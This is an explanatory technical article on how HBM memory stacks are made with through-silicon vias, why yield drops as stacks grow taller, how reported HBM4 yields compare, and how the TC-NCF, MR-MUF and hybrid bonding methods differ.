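# Through-silicon via stacking and yield in HBM memory

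## How is an HBM stack built, and what does a TSV do?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits right beside a processor and exchanges data with it over a very wide connection. Each unit is a stack of bare chips, called dies. The bottom die is a logic chip, and above it are up to sixteen dies of DRAM, the kind of memory that laptops and servers use as working memory. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run vertically through the dies and carry signals and power up and down the stack. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production. Their main HBM customers design AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar processors that train and run AI models.

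### Why the memory is wide, close and stacked

An accelerator that runs a language model sits idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that for every new token (a word or piece of a word), the processor reads the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, from HBM. The processor also reads a stored record of the conversation so far. For most such work, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory limits the speed.

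A designer can move more data by making each line faster or by adding lines, and HBM relies mostly on adding lines. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025), a presentation from the market researcher TrendForce, gives figures for HBM4 and for DDR5, the standard server memory. A DDR5 chip has 4 data lines, each running at 4.8 to 6.4 gigabits a second, for a total of about 3 gigabytes a second. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 lines, each running at 8 to 10 gigabits a second, for a total of more than 2,000 gigabytes a second. At either end of these ranges, an HBM4 line is less than twice as fast as a DDR5 line, but the stack has 512 times as many lines as the chip.

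HBM must sit close to the processor because its interface is so wide. Every line needs its own wire, and an ordinary circuit board has no room for a thousand or more wires in so small a space. The HBM and the processor therefore share an interposer, a thin slab, usually of silicon, with much finer wiring than a board. Hsu puts the path between the two at about 6 mm. Space next to the processor is limited, however. Patel and colleagues point out that HBM can occupy only two of the processor's four edges, because the other two carry the rest of the chip's connections. The only way to add capacity at a given spot is therefore to stack the memory vertically.

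JEDEC, the industry body that sets HBM standards, doubled the number of data lines in HBM4, the standard it published in April 2025. A "12-high" stack has twelve DRAM dies, not counting the logic chip at the bottom.

| Generation | Data lines per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Usual stack heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 1.0–1.25 TB/s | 8-high and 12-high |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 2.0–2.6 TB/s | 12-high in production, 16-high in qualification |
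| HBM4E | 2,048 | above 3 TB/s | 12-high samples |

The bandwidths come from Hsu, and the HBM3E heights come from Siemens (2026). JEDEC's HBM4 standard also permits 4-high and 8-high stacks. SK hynix itself reported the production status of HBM4 in a talk at the Hot Chips conference, which ServeTheHome covered in *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). SK hynix shipped 12-high samples of the newer HBM4E in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026). Samsung had sent out its own on 29 May, according to *HBM4E竞速开启，SK海力士与三星电子抢跑* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

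### The parts of a stack

The logic chip at the bottom is the base die, or buffer die. *The Era of High Bandwidth Memory*, a 2016 slide deck by SK hynix's Kevin Tran, shows that it contains an interface to the processor, a field of TSVs that leads up to the memory, and an area of test circuits. Above it are the DRAM dies, also called core dies. TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025) gives their thickness as 30 to 50 µm, at most about half that of a sheet of paper.

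Microbumps, which are tiny copper pillars capped with tin-silver solder, join the dies in the stack. Each microbump connects the end of a via in one die to the matching contact on the next die. An insulating material called underfill fills the gaps between the bumps and supports the joints.

For HBM4, SK hynix listed more than 20,000 TSVs and 16,148 microbumps on the base, on a part measuring 12.8 by 11 mm. The TSV count is almost certainly per die, because spreading it over twelve dies would leave about 1,700 each, too few for the 2,048 data lines alone. Only about a tenth of the vias can be data lines. The others carry commands, test signals and, above all, power. DRAM cells lose their charge and need constant refreshing, which draws a lot of current up through the whole stack. Patel and colleagues describe how SK hynix handled this in HBM3E by spreading power vias all around the die instead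 of placing them in two separate banks. The number of TSVs rose almost sixfold, and the voltage lost on the way up fell by as much as 75% on one of the supply lines.

The vias take up area that could have held memory. At the spacing Patel and colleagues give, about 40 µm, 20,000 vias would fill some 32 mm², nearly a quarter of the HBM4 footprint. The same analysts find that SK hynix's DDR4 stores 85% more bits per square millimetre than its HBM3. They attribute the difference to the vias, though the extra circuitry for so many data lines probably accounts for some of it. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel works, reported from the ISSCC 2026 chip conference that Samsung made room for HBM4's additional vias by moving to a newer DRAM process with smaller memory cells.

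The top die has no die above it to pass signals or power to, so unlike the others it needs no TSVs and needs bumps on only one side. Makers also leave it much thicker than the others so that it can withstand later handling.

### Making the vias

SK hynix divides chipmaking into a front end, the processing of wafers, and a back end, which covers packaging and testing. The vias belong to the front end. (Confusingly, engineers call the upper wiring of a chip the "back end of line", although it too is front-end work.)

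A factory can make the vias before the transistors ("via-first"), after the transistors but before the wiring is complete ("via-middle"), or after all the wiring ("via-last"). Copper would not survive the heat of making transistors, and *A review of advances in pixel detectors* (2017) lists polysilicon, a far poorer conductor, for via-first. Via-last holes must either go down through the finished wiring, which the same review calls difficult, or come up from the back of a thinned wafer. They also tend to be wider, at 10 to 20 µm from the front and 5 to 20 µm from the back, compared with 3 to 5 µm for the smallest via-middle vias. Via-middle allows copper and narrow holes, and the upper wiring can run across the tops of the filled vias and connect to them. Hsu states that every HBM supplier uses via-middle.

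Making the vias starts with a hard mask that leaves openings where they will go. Plasma etching then cuts the holes, usually by the Bosch process, which alternates between a gas that removes silicon and one that coats the walls with a protective film, so that the next round of etching goes down and not sideways. Shen and Chen's (2017) review of the whole sequence, *Three-Dimensional Integrated Circuit (3D IC) Key Technology*, gives a rate of 5 to 10 µm a minute, so a 50 µm hole takes five to ten minutes. Each round leaves a small ripple in the wall, and these ripples cause much of the later trouble because every subsequent layer has to cover them. Etching can also leave notches in the bottom corners and spikes of silicon on the floor.

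The next step is to add the liner, a film of silicon dioxide or silicon nitride that insulates the copper from the surrounding silicon. If the film is too thin, current leaks from the via into the die. For holes narrower than 3 µm, Shen and Chen favour atomic layer deposition, which builds the film one atomic layer at a time. In one test they cite, it left about 95 nm of oxide on the walls and floor of a hole 3 µm wide and 50 µm deep.

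A barrier of titanium, tantalum or a nitride of either metal covers the liner. It helps the copper stick and keeps hot copper from diffusing into the silicon, where it would ruin transistors. A thin layer of copper, called the seed, covers the barrier and conducts the current for plating. The usual deposition method covers deep holes poorly, and Shen and Chen report difficulty when the depth is more than ten times the width. Any gap in the seed leaves a void because copper can't grow there. Voids can also form if the seed oxidises before plating. In one experiment on vias 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep, this oxidation caused voids near the top once the wafers had waited ten days between seeding and plating.

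The wafer then goes into a plating bath. With plain direct current, copper can close the mouth of the hole before the inside is full, leaving a void that raises the via's resistance or breaks the connection. Three additives counter this by making the hole fill from the bottom. A suppressor settles on the flat surface and slows growth there, an accelerator diffuses into the hole and speeds growth, and a leveler slows growth at the rim. In one experiment in Shen and Chen's review, vias 8 µm wide and 56 µm deep were filled without voids in 20 minutes.

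Filled vias still need heat treatment, or annealing. Copper expands by 17.6 parts per million per degree Celsius and silicon by only 2.6. If a 50 µm via warms by 400 °C, its copper grows about 0.3 µm longer than the silicon around it, which can crack or lift the insulating layers above. The factory therefore heats the wafer before it builds the upper wiring, lets the copper bulge, and polishes the bulge away. In tests on vias 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, the copper began to protrude at 350 °C and bulged clearly at 450 °C. The difference in expansion also strains the silicon beside the via. UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, found in 2012 that its via-middle process changed the current through a transistor by less than 3% at distances of 5 µm or more. Designers leave the ring within that distance free of transistors, which adds to the area vias use.

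Polishing removes the surplus copper and then the barrier beneath it, so metal remains only in the holes. Too much polishing leaves the copper dished. In *Double-Sided Fabrication of Low-Leakage-Current Through-Silicon Vias*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) worry that polishing also spreads copper contamination. In the laboratory, they instead make holes all the way through the wafer, then line and plate them from both sides. HBM makers fill holes that are closed at the bottom, probably because a wafer thin enough for through-holes is hard to handle and plate, as *Copper Electrodeposition for 3D Integration* (2008) explains. After polishing, the factory adds the upper wiring, which completes the front-end work.

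### How large the vias are

In a finished HBM stack, the die's thickness determines the via's length, so both are about 30 to 50 µm. The width is less certain because each maker treats its TSV design as proprietary. Shen and Chen give a general range of 2 to 10 µm wide and 20 to 60 µm deep for vias that pass through working chips. UMC's vias, at 6 µm by 54 µm, fall within that range, and HBM vias probably do too.

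In *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, written for the toolmaker Applied Materials, An and Zhao (2026) claim that the company's newest plating machine fills holes less than 3 µm wide and more than ten times as deep as they are wide, without leaving voids. Because this is a vendor's claim about what its machine can do, it is weak evidence about the vias in HBM now on sale.

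### Testing, thinning and cutting

The maker tests the wafers before stacking. A die that passes is called a known good die, though at this stage that mostly means it works as memory. Tran's slides show the routine for DRAM wafers: a period of electrical stress to bring out early failures, then hot and cold tests, then repair. Base wafers get a separate logic test. No probe can send a current through the TSVs yet, because their lower ends are still buried in silicon. The slides list a check of every TSV for breaks and short circuits among HBM's tests, but the full path can't be checked until the dies are stacked.

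According to an SK hynix primer on packaging, bumps are next added to the front of the wafer. A rotating blade then trims the wafer's edge, because thinning would otherwise leave a sharp rim that chips, and a crack from the rim can spread far enough inward to ruin the wafer. The wafer is then attached face down to a carrier, a second wafer that holds it flat, using a temporary adhesive that must be even and free of bubbles.

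A grinder then thins the wafer from the back, removing about 95% of the standard 775 µm thickness. The carrier keeps the remaining silicon from bending, but grinding can still crack it. The grinder stops just short of the vias, and an etch removes more silicon until the copper tips stick out. If the via holes vary in depth or the adhesive varies in thickness, some tips stay buried and leave open circuits, while others stick out too far. Loose copper can also contaminate the bare silicon at this stage.

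*Through Silicon Via (TSV) Wafer Finishing & Flip Chip Placement* (2018), a brochure from the packaging company Amkor, calls this stage the "middle end of line". The industry doesn't agree on where the stage belongs. Hsu counts the thinning as back-end work, while Patel and colleagues list the thinning machines under the front end. Two estimates of a company's "TSV capacity" may therefore cover different equipment.

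Once the vias are exposed, the maker forms contacts on the back of the wafer so that each DRAM die can connect to the dies above and below it. The maker then removes the carrier with heat, a laser, solvent or mechanical lifting, depending on the adhesive. Removing it can chip or crack the thin wafer, deform the bumps or leave residue on them, and SK hynix calls this one of the more difficult steps. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies.

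### From dies to a stack beside a processor

The base wafer stays whole and on its carrier while a machine stacks cut DRAM dies on it, placing one on each base die and then adding more on top until the stack reaches its full height. Heat melts the solder to form the joints, either as each die is placed or for the entire stack at once, depending on the maker's method. Bumps can miss their pads, and solder can fail to stick or can trap voids. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) looked for these faults with a 3D X-ray microscope, using experimental HBM-like stacks with 50 µm dies and bumps 40 µm apart. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars* reports that mechanical stress concentrates at the microbumps and between the base die and the first memory die.

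Molding compound then encases the stacks, the carrier comes off the base wafer, and a grinder thins the assembly to its final thickness. SK hynix tests the stacks while they are still on the wafer, then saws them apart. It ships each finished stack that has passed its tests as a "known good stacked die".

The buyer's packaging contractor mounts the stacks and the processor on the interposer. Hsu lists eight stacks for each of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors. HBM goes in early and stays there, unlike the memory on an ordinary computer board, which goes in last and which a technician can replace. A stack that fails after mounting therefore puts an expensive package at risk. Tran's slides describe two repairs that are still possible after assembly, rerouting a signal from a broken line to another and replacing defective rows of memory cells. Heat is a more lasting problem. Younsoo Kim,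 a technical manager at SK hynix, told Semiconductor Engineering that a 2 °C rise in the processor's temperature warms the HBM beside it by at least 5 to 10 °C.

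## Why does yield fall as stacks grow taller?

A maker normally can't sell an HBM stack with a dead layer, and it can't take the stack apart to recover the good dies because underfill and molding compound hold everything together. Each added die therefore lowers yield, the share of stacks that pass, even if the maker gets no worse at adding dies.

### The arithmetic of a stack

Patel and colleagues use a simple model in which each bond between neighbouring dies succeeds with probability y, independently of the others. A stack with n bonds then survives with probability yⁿ. A 12-high stack has twelve bonds, because the lowest DRAM die is also bonded to the base die.

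| Yield per bond | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92.3% | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 98% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 72.4% |

Patel and colleagues report a stack yield of 87% for twelve bonds at 99% each, but their formula gives 88.6%. By the same formula, each bond must succeed about 97.2% of the time for 80% of 8-high stacks to survive bonding, rising to 98.2% for 12-high stacks and 98.6% for 16-high.

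A "bond" here is a whole layer of joints. If each layer of SK hynix's HBM4 had 16,148 microbumps, as the base does, and all of them had to work, a 98.2% yield per bond would allow about one bad microbump in 870,000. The real tolerance is looser, because many bumps carry power in parallel and some are dummies that carry no power or signals.

A stack can also fail because some DRAM and base dies pass their wafer tests despite being faulty. If a share q of the DRAM dies that pass are good, and a share b of the base dies, the stack yield is b × (q × y)ⁿ, where y is the yield of each bond and n is the number of DRAM dies. With invented but plausible values of 99% for y, 99.5% for q and 99% for b, the yield is 87.8% at 8-high, 82.6% at 12-high and 77.8% at 16-high.

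Each failure also wastes more dies as the stack grows. One bad bond in a 16-high stack can force the maker to scrap sixteen working DRAM dies and a base die. With the same invented figures, a maker uses 14.5 DRAM dies for every good 12-high stack and 20.6 for every good 16-high one.

The same multiplication applies to failures after the stack leaves the factory. *Hot Chips '26* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) transcribes part of a talk in which Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni described a package with two GPUs and eight 12-high stacks. Memory makes up about 90% of the package's silicon, and one unreliable DRAM die compromises the whole package. If each of the 96 DRAM dies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in use, about one package in eleven would contain a failed die.

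### Where the simple model goes wrong

The twelfth bond is probably harder to make than the first, but the formula treats them as equally hard. Patel and colleagues point out that a slight tilt, harmless over a few layers, can add up to an unacceptable one higher in the stack. Uneven pressure during bonding causes warpage, which builds up in the same way.

Suppose the first bond fails 0.5% of the time and each later bond fails 0.1 percentage points more often than the one below it. The stack yield is then 93.4% at 8-high, 88.1% at 12-high and 81.8% at 16-high. Up to twelve layers, this is close to the yield from a constant 99% per bond, but at sixteen it is more than three points lower. Projecting a maker's 16-high yield from its 12-high results would therefore give too high a figure.

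The assumption that bonds fail independently errs in the other direction, by underestimating yield. An oven at the wrong temperature can spoil several layers of one stack, and a badly warped die can open joints above and below it. For a given average failure rate, this clustering raises yield because the failures land in fewer stacks. If twelve bonds each fail 1% of the time, the yield can't drop below 88%, even if no two failures land in the same stack. Independence gives 88.6%, close to that minimum. If all twelve bonds failed together in the same 1% of stacks, the yield would be 99%.

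This limits what outsiders can infer from a stack yield. Even if bonding caused all the losses, an 80% yield at 12-high could result from an average bond success rate anywhere from 80% to 98.3%, depending on how the failures cluster.

### Spare vias and repair

Makers also rescue some faulty stacks with spare vias. Each spare sits next to a group of regular vias, with small switches in the dies at either end. For example, a group might have eight signals and nine vias. If the maker finds in testing that the third via is broken, the switches move the third signal to the fourth via, the fourth signal to the fifth, and so on until the eighth signal uses the spare. Both ends have to shift the signals in the same way, so the maker stores the setting permanently in the chips. This also works for a broken microbump, since it lies on the same path.

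Spare connections can greatly improve yield. If a stack had twelve bonds with 2,000 signal connections each, and each connection had a one-in-100,000 chance of being broken, only 79% of stacks would have every connection intact. With one spare for every eight signals, a group of nine connections would fail only if two or more broke, which would ruin about one stack in 90,000.

Real spares do worse than that because neighbouring vias tend to fail together. A patch of contamination or a lifted corner can disable the spare along with the vias it protects. Spares also don't help with a cracked die, and a via that leaks current into the silicon may need disconnecting as well as bypassing. Replacing defective rows of memory cells saves some other stacks, so y and q in the formula should stand for the shares of bonds and dies that work after repair.

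### The height limit makes each die harder to handle

Taller stacks would be easier to make if they could simply be taller. Through HBM3E, JEDEC limited the whole stack to 720 µm, and with HBM4 it raised the limit to 775 µm. Jaesik Lee, who runs package engineering at SK hynix's American arm, explained the newer number at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, the processor and the memory both get ground back to bare silicon before a cold plate goes on top. Processors come from wafers 775 µm thick, so any taller stack would stick up above the processor beside it. Patel and colleagues add that chipmaking equipment can't accept thicker processor wafers, although a packaging firm could in principle raise the processor instead. (Proposals for a higher limit belong with the debate over bonding methods.)

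Under a fixed height limit, more layers require thinner dies and narrower gaps. Tom's Hardware reports that SK hynix's 16-high HBM4 has core dies "around 50 microns" thick and half the gap of the 12-high version. That thickness can't be right, because fifteen such dies would take up 750 µm of the 775 µm limit, leaving too little room for the thicker top die, the base die and sixteen gaps.

TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High* (2026) gives a figure of 30 µm, citing EE Times on the 16-high part that SK hynix showed in January. That figure does fit, since fifteen dies at 30 µm take up 450 µm and leave 325 µm for everything else. The "around 50" may be a 12-high figure put in the wrong sentence, or a loose version of the "sub-50-micron" in the same article.

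A die's stiffness varies with the cube of its thickness, so a 30 µm die is only about a fifth as stiff as a 50 µm one. The thinner die warps and breaks more easily, and the narrower gap leaves less margin for a warped die to make contact. Lee said the main manufacturing challenge of 16-high stacks was filling the halved gaps while controlling warpage. Going from twelve layers to sixteen therefore raises n and probably lowers y too, even without accumulated tilt.

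### The yields in the press

Nearly all public yield figures for HBM4 come from unnamed sources in the Korean press. In the best-known case, the Seoul Economic Daily reported on 9 August 2026 that Samsung's HBM4 yield was close to 80%, up from below 60% when mass production began in February, as relayed in 许's *三星HBM4良率达80%"黄金线"，英伟达Vera Rubin供货提速*. Samsung had not planned to reach 80%, a level the industry regards as mature, until the end of the year. 강 (2026) gave the same figures a day later in *삼성 HBM4 수율 80%···'기술 추격'서 '물량 공세'로*, and TrendForce's *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) rounded the yield up to 80%. These reports probably amount to a single piece of evidence.

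The direction, at least, is believable, since *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) had reported three weeks earlier that some in the industry put the figure at about 70%. But neither 许 nor 강 states whether the yield covers stacking alone or everything from the wafer onwards. If it covers only the bonding of 12-high stacks, the simple formula implies that failures per bond fell from at least 4.2% to about 1.8%.

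*삼성, HBM4E 수율 70% 넘겼다…HBM 초격차 총력전* (정 and 임, 2026) reports that Samsung's chief technology officer, Song Jai-hyuk, told an internal briefing on 30 June that the "reliability test yield" for HBM4E had passed 70%. Reliability tests check whether parts keep working under stress. HBM4E was still in development, so the figure reveals little about factory output. *Samsung crosses major milestone in flagship AI memory chip production* (Shaik, 2026) gives 70% as a target for HBM4E before its launch in 2027. The two reports are consistent if the target refers to production.

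SK hynix has been vaguer. On its July earnings call, it described its HBM4 production yield as stable but gave no number, according to *HBM4 Yield and Quality Stable… HBM4E Mass Production in 2027* (Song and Choi, 2026). On 28 October, it ranked its yields in both wafer processing and packaging among the industry's best. *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* (조, 2026) put the HBM4 yield in the mid-60s percent on 6 November. On 12 November, *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (杨, 2026) relayed a Chosun Biz report that the yield had passed 70%, but noted that the company hadn't confirmed this. Six days is too short for that much real improvement, so the figures probably refer to different dates or measures.

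In February 2025, well before mass production, TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that SK hynix had reached 70% yield in tests of 12-high HBM4. Comparing that test result with the later figures would misleadingly suggest that the company's yield fell slightly over 21 months.

We can't tell whether Samsung's reported 80% yield is better than SK hynix's 70%. A maker that gets 90% of its dies through wafer testing and 80% of its stacks through assembly could honestly report 80% for stacking or 72% for the whole process. That 8-point difference is nearly as large as the reported gap between the companies. The makers also use different generations of DRAM, and a stricter final test lowers the yield of an identical product.

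A rise in yield within one company is more meaningful, provided the company keeps the same definition of yield. Raising yield from 60% to 70% produces about 16.7% more good stacks from the same input, as 杨 notes, and raising it from 60% to 80% produces a third more.

TweakTown quotes an SK hynix vice president, Kwon, as saying that the company's HBM3E chips had almost reached their 80% yield target in a year when it was concentrating on 8-high stacks. If that was a stacking yield, reaching 80% required only 97.2% per bond. A 12-high stack would need a higher yield per bond to reach the same 80%.

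### Are the losses in the wafers or in the stacking?

In August 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that yield was "more of a problem at the front end", meaning in wafer processing, although the formula makes stacking look like the obvious cause. The main reason they give is power delivery. Each DRAM die draws current through the dies beneath it, so the lowest vias carry the supply for the whole stack.

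If all n dies in a stack draw equal current through equal resistance at each level, the voltage drop to the top die grows as n(n+1)/2. The drop is 36 units at 8-high, 78 at 12-high and 136 at 16-high. Going from 12 to 16 dies therefore increases it by about three quarters, unless the maker reduces the resistance, for example by adding power vias. A top die that gets too little voltage during a refresh can fail even when every joint is sound.

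SK hynix added power vias to HBM3E to address this problem. Patel and colleagues also credit power delivery for Micron's success with HBM3E after it had skipped standard HBM3, though they note that nobody had yet verified Micron's claim of 30% lower power use. Another reason they give for falling yield is heat. A stack has to reach its promised speed without getting too hot, and it can fail to do so even with no broken connections.

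These are good reasons to think that via design separates strong makers from weak ones. They are weaker evidence about where most units fail, because Patel and colleagues don't report wafer and stacking yields separately. Power faults are also hard to assign to one stage. The via layout may cause them, but they appear only once the dies are stacked, so a factory could count them as stacking losses.

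Samsung's figures suggest that stacking reduced yield more than DRAM fabrication did, at least early on. 권 reports that the yield of 1c, the DRAM process behind Samsung's HBM4, had passed 80% early in 2026, while HBM4 itself was below 60% in February. If the HBM4 figure counts losses from the wafer onwards, the later steps yielded less than 75% (60 divided by 80). If it starts with tested dies, they yielded less than 60%. Either way, Samsung lost more after the DRAM wafer tests than before them.

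By August this argument no longer works, because an overall yield near 80% could come from wafer and stacking yields of about 89% each, or from many other combinations.

Even the February comparison depends on what "1c yield" means. TweakTown's *Samsung's 1c DRAM yields leap* quotes an insider who, before HBM4 production began, gave targets for the year of 60% in cold tests and 70 to 80% in hot tests. The same process can therefore have two yields, depending on the test. And if the 80% describes ordinary 1c memory without vias, any dies lost while making or exposing the vias, the loss Patel and colleagues have in mind, would wrongly count against stacking. On balance, stacking and final testing probably reduced Samsung's yield more than wafer processing did when HBM4 production began. The published numbers are not enough to tell whether the same was true for SK hynix, or for Samsung by the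 autumn.

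## How do the bonding methods differ, and why is hybrid bonding late?

How often each bond succeeds depends partly on how the maker joins the dies. HBM makers use two methods, both based on solder microbumps. Samsung and Micron use thermocompression bonding with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). SK hynix used it too until 2019, when it switched to mass reflow with molded underfill (MR-MUF). Engineers have long expected hybrid bonding, which needs no solder, to replace both, but no maker yet mass-produces HBM with it.

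### TC-NCF

In TC-NCF, the maker applies the underfill before the joints form, by covering the bumps with a soft insulating film. A bonding machine then lines up a die with the one below and presses it down while heating it. The film softens and flows aside, the bumps push through to the pads, and the solder melts. The film hardens around the joints, and the machine starts on the next die.

A thin die tends to curl when heated. In thermocompression bonding, the machine presses the die flat and can hold it in place until the solder sets. Patel, Koch and Xie (2024), in *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking*, give this control over warpage as the reason the first HBM used thermocompression.

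The method is slow, however. A 300 mm wafer holds about 600 base dies of the size SK hynix used for HBM3, so filling it with 12-high stacks takes about 7,200 cycles of heating and pressing. The force also limits the number of bumps, because more bumps require more pressure to get through the film, and too much pressure cracks the die.

### MR-MUF

MR-MUF forms the solder joints before adding the underfill. A machine dips each die in flux, a chemical that strips oxide from metal so that solder can stick, and places it on the stack. An oven then melts the solder in all the stacks on the wafer at once. Liquid epoxy compound then flows into the gaps between the dies and around the stacks and hardens, serving as both underfill and casing.

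The bumps don't have to push through a film, so there can be more of them. SK hynix claims up to four times as many "thermal dummy bumps" as with TC-NCF. These bumps carry heat but no signals. In the basic method, though, nothing holds the dies flat in the oven, and the compound has to reach the middle of every narrow gap without trapping air.

### Why SK hynix buys thermocompression bonders

SK hynix places a die and forms its final joints in separate steps, but some press reports describe its method as thermocompression because the company also buys thermocompression bonders. TrendForce reports that SK hynix ordered seven from the toolmaker ASMPT in November 2025, and that its main supplier has long been Hanmi Semiconductor.

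The 12-high HBM3 of 2023 needed dies 40% thinner than the 8-high version, and they bent too easily for the original process. SK hynix addressed this with Advanced MR-MUF. As the machine places each die, it applies a burst of high heat that fuses the bumps to thin pads on the die below, which holds the die in place and limits warpage. The thermocompression bonders are presumably used for this step. Mass reflow still forms the final joints, and the underfill still goes in afterwards.

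SK hynix made two other changes, according to an interview with its engineers. It treated the thinned wafers to keep them from bending, and it forced a new compound into the gaps under vacuum with 70 tons of pressure. According to the same interview, Advanced MR-MUF has about three times the productivity and 2.5 times the heat dissipation, but the baseline is unclear. Elsewhere, SK hynix claims a 1.6-fold improvement for the compound alone but only 10% for finished HBM3E over 8-high HBM3, which is the figure most relevant to a buyer.

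| | TC-NCF | MR-MUF |
|---|---|---|
| Force | High, on each die in turn | Low during reflow, high during molding |
| Heating | A full bonding cycle for each die | One reflow for all stacks, plus brief tacking in the advanced version |
| Throughput | Limited by the bonding cycles | Higher, because the final joints form in a batch |
| Number of bumps | Limited by the bonding force | Higher |
| Heat removal | Through a thin film and fewer bumps | Through a more conductive compound and more bumps |
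| Typical defects | Cracked dies, film trapped in joints | Open joints from warpage, voids in the compound |

### SK hynix's evidence

Much of the public evidence for MR-MUF comes from *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, a 2023 conference paper by Lee, Park and other SK hynix engineers. They built 8-high HBM3 stacks with 15 µm gaps and tried to eliminate open joints and voids.

At 220 °C, all the joints formed as long as the memory dies warped by no more than 20 µm in either direction. Failures occurred mainly at the bottom of the stack, where the first die meets the base wafer, and at the top, under the thicker last die. Lee and colleagues had been completing one stack before starting the next, which put dies from the same part of a DRAM wafer on top of one another. Such dies tend to warp alike, so their curvature added up. The team then placed dies layer by layer across the whole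 base wafer, which mixed the shapes within each stack and raised the tolerated warpage to 30 µm.

Molding the wafer face up left voids about 200 µm wide under the centres of most dies. Turning it face down helped, but some voids remained near the centre of the wafer, where the compound first landed. Lee and colleagues then lined up the dispensing path with the centre of each die, and they found no voids when they inspected the result with sound waves.

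With each data line running at 2 gigabits a second, the memory in the MR-MUF stack was 14 °C cooler than in an 8-high TC-NCF stack. (The paper's abstract gives this as the maximum temperature, but its results section gives it as the average.) SK hynix ran this comparison itself, and its MR-MUF stack had both more bumps and a different underfill, so the test can't separate their effects. Lee and colleagues attribute the cooling to the bumps, while Patel, Koch and Xie emphasise the underfill's higher conductivity.

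The gap-filling result may not hold for taller stacks either. The compound contained filler particles up to 3 µm across, which would flow less easily through the much narrower gaps of 16-high HBM4.

### Samsung's case for the film

Samsung (2024) promoted an improved film, Advanced TC-NCF, when it announced 12-high HBM3E that February. It said it had narrowed the gaps between chips to 7 µm, the smallest in the industry, and eliminated voids. SK hynix's gaps in 12-high HBM3 were 13% narrower than in the 8-high version, or about 13 µm if the 2023 paper's stack is the baseline.

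A narrower gap saves height and also helps with heat. A 7 µm layer has just over half the thermal resistance of a 13 µm layer of the same material, so Samsung's film could match a compound with nearly twice its conductivity. Samsung also uses small bumps for signals and large ones where heat must be removed, a mix that it claims improves yield. According to its HBM3E product page, the new film improves thermal resistance by 11% over the previous generation. That comparison is with Samsung's own earlier product, so it can't be used to check SK hynix's 14 °C figure.

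The non-conductive film doesn't seem to have prevented Samsung from making 12-high HBM4 in volume, given the reported yield of nearly 80%. The physical evidence favors MR-MUF for throughput and probably for heat removal, and TC-NCF for control over each die. No public study compares the two methods on the same dies, so these advantages don't show which one yields better.

### How hybrid bonding works

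A die made for hybrid bonding has a flat insulating surface with copper pads set into it. The maker joins insulator to insulator and copper to copper, without solder or underfill.

Hybrid bonding starts with polishing. Kumar, Sekhar and colleagues, in *Process Challenges in Thin Wafers Fabrication with Double Side Hybrid Bond Pads*, describe a four-die memory test stack built in Singapore. They polished the insulator to a roughness below 0.3 nm and kept the copper less than 5 nm below it. Plasma then activates the surface, and a water rinse leaves chemical groups on it. A machine aligns the dies and brings them together at room temperature, where these groups form weak bonds that hold the dies in place. Annealing strengthens the bonds between the insulators. The heat also expands the copper until the pads meet, and atoms diffuse across the boundary to make one piece of metal.

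Hybrid bonding saves substantial height by eliminating the gaps between dies. In a 20-high stack with 30 µm dies, the nineteen dies below the top one take up 570 µm, and twenty gaps of 7 µm take up 140 µm. Under the current 775 µm limit, that leaves only 65 µm for the base die and the thicker top die. Without the gaps, about 205 µm would remain, nearly as much as in a 16-high stack with 7 µm gaps. Hybrid bonding also removes the underfill, which conducts heat poorly.

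### Why hybrid bonding threatens yield

Molten solder can make up for small differences in height, but hybrid bonding requires surfaces that are flat to within nanometres. According to *YAP+* (Chen and Gupta, 2025), a particle 1 µm thick can leave a void hundreds of micrometres wide. Sawing, grinding and handling dies produce particles.

Chen and Gupta's yield model covers particles, misalignment and variations in the depth of the copper. In one example every pad is essential, so almost any particle that lands on a die ruins it. At 0.1 particles per square centimetre, roughly one in ten 1 cm² dies, which are a little smaller than HBM dies, would fail. Cutting the density to 0.01 raises the yield to about 99%, counting only particle damage. After twelve bonds, about 30% of stacks would be undamaged at the higher density and about 89% at the lower.

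These figures are illustrative. Chen and Gupta checked the model against their own simulator and had no factory results to compare it with. Real HBM also has duplicate and spare connections, though a void that wide could easily disable the spares too.

Testing makes contamination worse, but skipping it would risk building bad dies into the stack. Pax Wang of UMC told Semiconductor Engineering, in *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, that "testing is a particle source", because a probe can damage the pads and shed debris. UMC therefore polishes the surface again after testing.

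The copper also has to sit at the right depth, because the pads don't meet during annealing if it is too low, and it can push the insulators apart if it is too high. Hotter annealing closes larger gaps because the copper expands more, but excessive heat can make DRAM cells lose their charge faster. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, identifies both heat and dishing (copper polished too low) as causes of delay. These problems are hard to solve separately because a cooler anneal requires more precise polishing.

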